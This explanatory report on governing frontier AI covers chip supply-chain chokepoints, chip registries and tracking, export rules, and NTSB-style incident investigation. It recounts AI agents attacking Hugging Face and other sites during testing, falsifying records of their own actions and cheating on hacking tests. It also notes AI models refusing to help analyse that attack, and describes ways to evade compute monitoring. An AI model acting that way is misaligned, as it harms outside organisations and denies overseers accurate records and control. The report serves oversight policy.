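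But those figures depend on people registering. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some might not if they thought they were unlikely to be caught. Someone planning a crime won't. Registration would also cover only modifications of models that the law already regulates, so it would miss capable models below the threshold. If that threshold were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, anyone could strip the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 without having to register.

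None of these measures would stop a person who downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and tells nobody. The last chance to prevent that is before the developer publishes the weights. Few companies release open-weight models near the frontier, so a small team of experts could examine each release closely. However, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot decide what to release in China, beyond the reach of American and European inspectors. The Next Web reported in August that even the voluntary American framework for testing models' hacking abilities did not cover open models.

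## Monitoring chips and data centres instead of developers

A regulator that can't track hundreds of developers might still be able to track the equipment they need. Large training runs use thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make those chips or own the data centres that house them. A stage of the supply chain that depends on so few firms or sites is called a compute chokepoint.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for using these chokepoints. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Officials can count them, detect large concentrations of them and keep them from particular buyers. The paper describes twelve possible mechanisms, from an international chip registry to hardware that limits how many chips can work together, although Sastry, Heim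 and colleagues disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

### A narrow supply chain

| Stage | Main firms | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC about 90% |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia well over half |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A little over 60% together |
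| Ownership of AI computing power | Five companies | 71% at the end of 2025 |

Belfield points out that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, between six and 59 manufacturers produce each of the dual-use (civilian and military) goods that nuclear exporters control.

Few companies operate at each stage of the chip supply chain because entry is expensive and difficult. ASML, a Dutch company, spent about two decades learning to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and its machines cost well over $100 million each. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and soon needs replacing with a better one, so only a manufacturer with enormous sales can afford to keep up. Nvidia holds its position partly because many developers have written their programs for its chips.

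The supply-chain stages with the fewest companies are also the least informative about AI development. ASML knows how many machines TSMC has bought but nothing about who trains which model. Cloud providers and data-centre operators know much more about that, but there are many more of them.

### How visible a large training run is

About 14,300 of Nvidia's B200 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in 90 days, and about 43,000 could finish it in 30. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the estimate is based on an assumed 40% of that speed, or 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 1.29 million chip-days.

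Each chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so 14,300 chips need about 29 megawatts. Many data centres use that much power, so someone with satellite photographs and electricity records could not tell which of them was training a model.

Bigger training runs are easier to see. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 140 megawatts for the same 90 days. Belfield expects a frontier run in 2030 could take five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and nobody could hide a site like that. Photographs of cooling equipment and new power lines are therefore good evidence of how much computing a very large site could do. But most of these sites belong to companies that regulators already know about.

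A leading developer can also hide a training run among its own chips. A 90-day run at the legal threshold would use about 32,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or roughly 2% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Counting chips and checking customers

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer. Later owners would report any resale, and auditors would visit to check that the chips were still there. The auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of an owner's chips had disappeared, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

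Much of this work needs care more than rare expertise, which helps a regulator that can't hire enough AI researchers. But a registry shows only who holds the chips. Companies that rent out chips know more about how their customers use them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators, somewhat as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. The provider would identify each customer and its ultimate owner, then record how many chips the customer used and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the time used and the chips' top speed gives the most computation the customer could have done, so the provider would not need to read the customer's data or code. If this figure passed a threshold, the provider would ask what the customer was doing and tell the regulator. It could also cut off a customer that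 refused to comply.

These checks are useful for finding an unfamiliar developer that rents its computers, but much less useful for Google, which trains its models on its own chips and would be checking itself. A customer could also divide a large run among several providers, and its full size would then be visible only if the providers or the regulator combined their records.

### Reports and random challenges

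Developers could also do the reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for models and 10²⁰ operations a second for data centres. A data centre with that capacity could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month at 40% of full speed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Caputo notes.

Belfield would build on such reports in stages. Companies would first give notice of a planned frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors would receive anonymised reports of chip usage at the largest data centres.

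Belfield cites a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to check those reports by sending cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A free chip can answer in time, so a missed deadline may mean that the chip is busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, which protects trade secrets but also makes it impossible to tell a dangerous run from a harmless one.

Inspectors could then visit the data centre, count the chips, compare the total with the registry and the usage reports, and check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' security features. Such a visit could readily reveal that a company has 20,000 more chips than it declared, but it is unlikely to show that a model is learning to deceive its testers.

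### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a distant chip seem close without stealing its key.

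*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from the data centres just across the Malaysian border.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers run the tool, which combines data from the servers with communication delays, to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the company will continue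 to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the requirement starts.

This covers a small part of the world's AI chips, and it leaves much of the checking to companies with a commercial interest in the result. Nvidia profits from each sale, so it has less reason than a regulator to search thoroughly for diverted chips. The US government suspects one of Nvidia's partners, Megaspeed, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

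### What American law does with the chokepoints

So far the United States has used its control over chips mainly to keep them from China. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in third countries when they could not import them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to five countries where officials fear diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

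The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores about 36,000 (2,250 × 16), so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. At the rate assumed earlier, 333 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller users of computing than any American law on AI safety does.

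In practice the rule will also make cloud providers check their customers, since they have to know where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That is close to the first step in Heim and co-authors' scheme. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, regardless of what it trains, so it wouldn't apply to an American developer recklessly training a model in Texas.

The Chip Security Act would add chip tracking. Congress has been considering it since May 2025, and in early December 2026 was about to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last senator whose approval the bills needed had agreed. None of the three bills is law yet. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18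 months.

Tracking methods could include inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). What Nvidia has since announced makes his account easy to believe.

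Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a tracking mechanism, and it describes on-site audits as "periodic", which doesn't have to mean random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the second weakness is serious because an owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to replace missing ones. Guards at the Upper Big Branch mine similarly warned the miners that inspectors had arrived.

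### Nuclear safeguards as a model

The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country declares how much material it has and where it is. Inspectors measure samples, review the accounts, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look for losses as small as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

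In the early 2020s the agency had around 280 inspectors for about 1,300 facilities and other locations. They made some 3,000 visits a year and spent about 14,000 days in the field, or about 11 days per site and 50 per inspector. If 300 data centres in the world were large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the same effort per site would take about 66 inspectors. Even if there were three times as many sites, 200 inspectors would be enough. That is a small workforce compared with those of the FDA or the mine inspectorate, and few of the inspectors would have to be AI researchers.

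Data centre inspections would reveal less about violations than nuclear inspections do. Missing plutonium is itself a sign of a violation, but a data centre with 14,300 busy chips may be training a dangerous model, a harmless one or a weather forecasting system. To find out, the regulator would need to talk to the developer and test the model, which would still take scarce experts. If 200 companies were training frontier models, inspections would give the regulator a reliable list of them. That would help, since a regulator can't sort developers by risk until it knows who they are, but overseeing each one would take as much work as before.

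After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was inspecting the country's declared facilities. The agency then sought wider rights, including access to undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate would need similar rights from the start.

Countries accept nuclear inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. This might well attract countries that have no chip industry. The bargain offers less to China, which is building its own chip industry and which American law already bars from importing many of the best chips.

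### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China, according to Faisal. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that sum would buy 50,000 chips. Even if all of them were H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, provided someone brought them together in one place.

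Better tracking should reduce smuggling, but it would not cover chips that never pass through an American company. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produces on older equipment. American inspectors have no right to count these chips.

Tighter restrictions on chips are also likely to make it harder for a government to see what its rivals are doing. As long as Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a cloud provider there has records of what they use. Once the new rule shuts them out, they have more reason to buy from Huawei and run the chips at home. Sastry and colleagues list this sort of decoupling among the risks of their approach.

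### Runs that no longer look large

A developer could avoid attention by spreading a training run over many sites. If it divided the 14,300 chips among 43 data centres, each would hold about 333 chips, use less than a megawatt and be at the threshold in the remote-access rule. However, chips training one model normally have to exchange a lot of data after every step, which is slow over long distances.

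Researchers are reducing that difficulty. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In tests on small models, it cut communication by a factor of 500. The remote-access rule partly addresses this by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning ones networked to work as one. But someone has to discover the link, and if a developer split its training across 43 providers in a dozen countries, each would see only a medium-sized customer.

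Efficiency is probably a bigger problem than distance, because it helps every developer, whether or not they are trying to hide. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. A model that now takes 14,300 chips for 90 days would, after three years, take about 530 of the same chips for the same time. The regulator could lower its threshold, but it would then have to collect reports from many more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

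Thresholds for training runs also miss the computation a model does while answering. Cloud records would show this computation because it runs on chips, but they would not easily show whether 10,000 chips were serving ordinary customers or running one very large search for flaws in banking software. A provider could look more closely at what the customer was running, but that would intrude further on the customer's privacy.

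### Harms too small to see

Most fine-tuning and use of AI models falls far below any threshold that a regulator could set for chips. In the earlier example, a company used 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune Llama 3.1 on its own documents. Sixty-four rented B200s would finish that in a little over an hour. A training run at the legal threshold is about 400,000 times larger.

Removing a model's safeguards can take even less computing, as can using a stolen or downloaded model to write fraudulent messages or break into a company's systems. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, too little for a cloud provider to notice. Sastry and colleagues also point to specialised models that need little computing but could still be dangerous. Even the training runs for these models might go unnoticed.

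Monitoring chips could still help a regulator learn that an unfamiliar company is training a very large model, and ask about the company's plans before anyone publishes the weights. This would be one of the most valuable uses of the system, but it works only where the regulator has authority over the company or its computers.

### Privacy and power

A system that records who uses large amounts of computing could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. For example, a cloud provider that also develops AI could learn that a rival had tripled its training budget. Governments could misuse the records, or deny chips to companies and researchers they disliked. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these risks and warn that badly designed controls could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them.

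They suggest that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, use methods that reveal as little as possible about the work being done, and reserve controls on chips for risks serious enough to justify action before any harm occurs. They also suggest that regulators periodically review which technologies still need controls, and that people affected have procedural protections.

The exemption for small users is probably the most important of these. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the system would cover a few dozen runs a year by rich companies, most of which must already disclose a good deal about their models, so the loss of privacy would be slight. But as training becomes more efficient, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same dangerous ability. After several years, it might be collecting records on universities and ordinary businesses. A law could prevent that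 by setting a minimum below which officials may not lower the threshold, but some dangerous models would eventually fall below that minimum.

Limits on the information a government collects do less to address concentrated power. A government that can switch off a developer's chips remotely, one of the mechanisms Sastry and colleagues discuss, has a great deal of power even if it knows little about the developer's work. It would be safer to give officials the right to count chips and ask questions, but require a court's approval before they cut anyone off. This would slow officials in an emergency, but the delay would hardly matter for a registry and a few hundred site visits a year, which don't require the power to cut anyone off.

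## Investigating AI incidents across developers and deployers

A cloud provider may not notice an attack that uses $1,000 of computing, but the victim probably will. Investigators can start from the harm and trace it back to whoever caused it, whether that is a frontier developer, a fine-tuner or a deployer. The number of investigators a government needs therefore depends mainly on the number of serious incidents, and only indirectly on how many companies train models.

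Reporting an incident, finding its cause and punishing those responsible are separate jobs that can interfere with one another. Engineers who expect a fine will report less and tell investigators less. American aviation therefore divides the work. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the FAA decides whether to penalise anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a similar separation for AI, because without it incident reports tend to be suppressed by companies or politicised by regulators.

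### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. It made the board fully independent in 1974, because the department's own rules and oversight might contribute to an accident. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for failing to train and oversee its workers properly. It also found that the FAA's ineffective inspections had contributed, a conclusion the FAA might not have reached about itself. The board is less independent of the president, who nominates its five members. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

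The NTSB has roughly 400 employees. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it completed 1,436 investigation reports that year and travelled to 242 accidents in the United States. The board members voted on only 18 of the reports, and staff issued the rest.

The law requires the board to investigate every civil aviation accident, but not all equally thoroughly. One investigator can investigate a light aircraft that ran off a runway, often without visiting the site, while an airliner crash takes a large team a year or more. Even so, the board's annual report includes about twenty pages of pipeline and railway accidents for which it did not complete a required investigation.

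The NTSB supplements its small staff with experts from the companies involved. After an airliner crash, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union can each supply technical specialists, who work under NTSB investigators. Boeing's engineers, for example, know where to find a part's design records and what an odd reading might mean. The specialists help collect facts but have no say in the board's finding of probable cause, although their company can submit its own account. The NTSB keeps lawyers and insurers off the team, and nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies still have an interest in steering investigators towards someone else's mistakes, but the NTSB can compel documents and testimony if it suspects something is missing.

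It has an impressive record for a body that can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptably resolved and 12 as not. These figures leave out recommendations that are still open, and some recipients would have acted anyway.

The board can also issue recommendations before its final report. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes five weeks later, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The full investigation took a year. An AI investigator would also need the ability to make early recommendations, since models change so quickly.

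### Two smaller boards

The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB, has had about $14 million a year and 40 to 50 staff to investigate accidents at refineries and chemical plants. Companies must report to it within eight hours any chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone. It has received hundreds of these reports since 2020 but opens a few full investigations a year, and by 2022 more than a dozen investigations were overdue. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026, arguing that other agencies could do its work. Those agencies also regulate chemical plants, so they would sometimes have to investigate their own failures.

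The Cyber Safety Review Board was a closer precedent for AI. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order, with members from government and industry who kept their other jobs. It had no power to compel evidence. In its best-known report, published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A presidential order is a quick way to create a board, but the next president can easily end it, so an AI board would be more secure if it had its own statute and budget.

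### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but some of the AI models its security team asked for help refused to analyse the attack. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune later reported that OpenAI had taken a week to realise this.

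On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days over three visits. That is 18 person-days on site, which is very little for an incident in which some 700 AI agents took part. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

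The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. An air crash investigator would consider most of these omitted questions essential.

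The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data. At first they received about 285 records of agents' activity. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for further gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

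That was a sensible check, and METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming. But the investigation became nearly complete only because OpenAI chose to keep cooperating. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it points out. METR also acknowledges being aware, while editing, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB doesn't have this concern when it investigates Boeing, because Boeing can't decline an investigation.

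AI agents did most of the investigators' reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the attackers whose reasoning they were reading. The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately false.

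In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of what the record showed them doing. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind. Future investigators may need logs that the model under investigation can't alter, just as pilots can't alter a flight recorder.

### Similar incidents at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta and British government researchers also reported models that tried to cheat on tests of their hacking ability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A supervisor at any one of these organisations might have treated its incident as a local mistake. An investigator who could compare the incidents would be more likely to ask whether a shared training or testing method was to blame.

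The companies' first accounts were also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes agents that had edited a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. An overseer of AI developers would not have thought to check the teacher's site, but the teacher might have noticed the edits and reported them if there had been somewhere to do so.

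In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer questions. The European Union has stronger powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The European Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

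The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine both companies.

A European investigation would therefore both look for the cause and decide on a punishment. The Commission can demand evidence that METR had to ask for, but the companies' lawyers will go over every answer. Anthropic could also conclude that disclosing its incidents was a mistake. A fine may well be justified if a company was careless, but a separate investigator would be more likely to get frank answers from its engineers.

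### Reporting duties and deadlines

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Review developers' reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Review reports |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Decide case by case |

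The EU's reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. The AI Act also requires the developer to investigate the incident. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the act doesn't specifically require the developer to report its findings, but the code of practice asks for more than the act does.

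None of these deadlines would have brought the Hugging Face intrusion to light sooner, because they start only when the developer learns of the incident, and Hugging Face knew first. California lets members of the public submit reports, but under the statute, published by Counsel Stack, officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. In July, officials could therefore have ignored a report from Hugging Face, which had the best early information.

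SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's definition of a critical safety incident, like New York's, mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophe, and the intrusion caused none of these. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026).

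A broader definition would bring in more near misses, which are the most useful reports because nobody has been badly hurt yet, but it would also require a better way to sort reports. California's form collects the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Those details are enough to spot an emergency but not to recognise that three companies have had the same problem. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make.

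The state keeps individual reports out of its public records, which should encourage companies to be candid. But the statute allows the Attorney General, who seeks the penalties, to pass incident reports to other officials, which suggests that the state's lawyers will see them. A company that wants to avoid a penalty will write its reports with those lawyers in mind. From January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year, so the first official figures should appear then.

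Public databases don't yet give regulators adequate information about AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, depend on voluntary reports and define incidents differently, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). FAS's *Emerging Technology* describes the existing databases as better suited to public accountability than to government use, and recommends that Congress set up a federal reporting system. The number of incidents in such databases may rise because AI is causing more harm or because journalists are paying more attention to AI.

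### When a fine-tuned open model causes the harm

Suppose an American pharmacy chain hires a contractor to fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model to answer customers' questions. The model gives several people dangerous advice about combining medicines, and two of them die. The Chinese developer has never heard of the pharmacy, and the contractor used far too little computing power to fall under any frontier AI law.

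| Who | What they hold | What they can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Customers' conversations and the assistant's instructions | Switch the assistant off or replace the model |
| Contractor | The fine-tuning data and any tests | Retrain its version and warn other clients |
| Cloud provider | Usage records and perhaps stored files | Suspend the service |
| Original developer | The original training data and test results | Publish a better version, but not recall copies |

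An overseer at the Chinese developer would have learned nothing about the deaths. An investigator who began at the pharmacy could find most of the evidence there and at the contractor's office. The investigator could also rerun the exact model, changing one instruction at a time to see when the dangerous advice disappeared. METR could not do that with OpenAI's deactivated model, so an open-weight model can be easier to investigate if somebody has kept the altered version.

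Investigators have to move quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes collecting the most perishable evidence first. Here that is probably the conversations, since a company may delete them automatically after a few weeks, while the weights could stay on a disk for years. The paper also shows that a deployer, a model provider and an outside regulator can reach different conclusions about the same incident because each has access to different evidence.

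Compelling the pharmacy and the contractor to hand this over would be harder. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't bind either of them. A health regulator might have authority over the pharmacy but not the contractor. Families who sued could demand documents from both, but a lawsuit takes years and often ends in a confidential settlement. Within days, an investigation board with legal powers like the NTSB's could order both to preserve their records, but it could not compel the Chinese developer.

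In Europe, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs and report serious incidents, first to the model's provider and then to the authorities. This order makes sense if the provider can fix the problem remotely, but it could waste time if the provider is a foreign company that has no contract or contact with the deployer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends telling both at once.

Once the board found the cause, it would also have to warn other users. After an air accident, the FAA can look up who owns the same type of aircraft and order repairs, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model. The contractor could contact its own clients, and a repository could post a warning on the model's page, but some users would never see either.

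The board would be much less useful against a criminal who ran the same model at home. Police would have to find that person first, and there might be no logs. An investigation would still help if it identified the security flaw the criminal had used, because the owners of vulnerable systems could then fix it without waiting for an arrest.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In a proposal reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents. It would be modeled on the NTSB and could work with outside experts such as METR. They point out that the only outsiders known to have examined the Hugging Face intrusion did so with OpenAI's consent. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) similarly argues for a legal duty to report incidents after a model's release, treating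 frontier AI as a security-critical industry like nuclear power and aviation.

Smaller steps are possible too. StateScoop reports a proposal that companies testing AI products under Utah's relaxed rules pledge to publish the findings of investigations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could speed up investigations because they would already have access and know the systems. The METR team started work more than two weeks after the attack ended and spent part of its six days learning how OpenAI had put the data together.

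A national board might need roughly 61 investigators. Suppose it carried out 20 full investigations a year, each taking five people six months, and 500 short reviews, each taking one person a week. The full investigations would need 50 people and the reviews about 11. At $350,000 per person, the staff would cost about $21 million a year, twice the regular budget of the American testing centre but far less than the cost of a team of 15 for each of 200 developers.

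Those 61 people could cover incidents at five developers or 200, and at any number of pharmacies, as long as the number of serious incidents stayed the same. If more developers or users tripled that number, the board would need about 180 investigators or would have to investigate a smaller share of incidents, as the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board already do. The board could borrow engineers from the companies involved, but it would need enough experts of its own to know when those engineers were leaving something out.

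The main weakness of investigation is that it starts after something has gone wrong. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and the Hugging Face intrusion offered a lesson with much less harm. A board could use incidents like it to find weaknesses before they lead to something worse, but only if companies notice their near misses and report them. If the first serious failure of some future model is a catastrophe, an investigation will come too late to prevent it, so developers whose models could cause one still need to be monitored beforehand.
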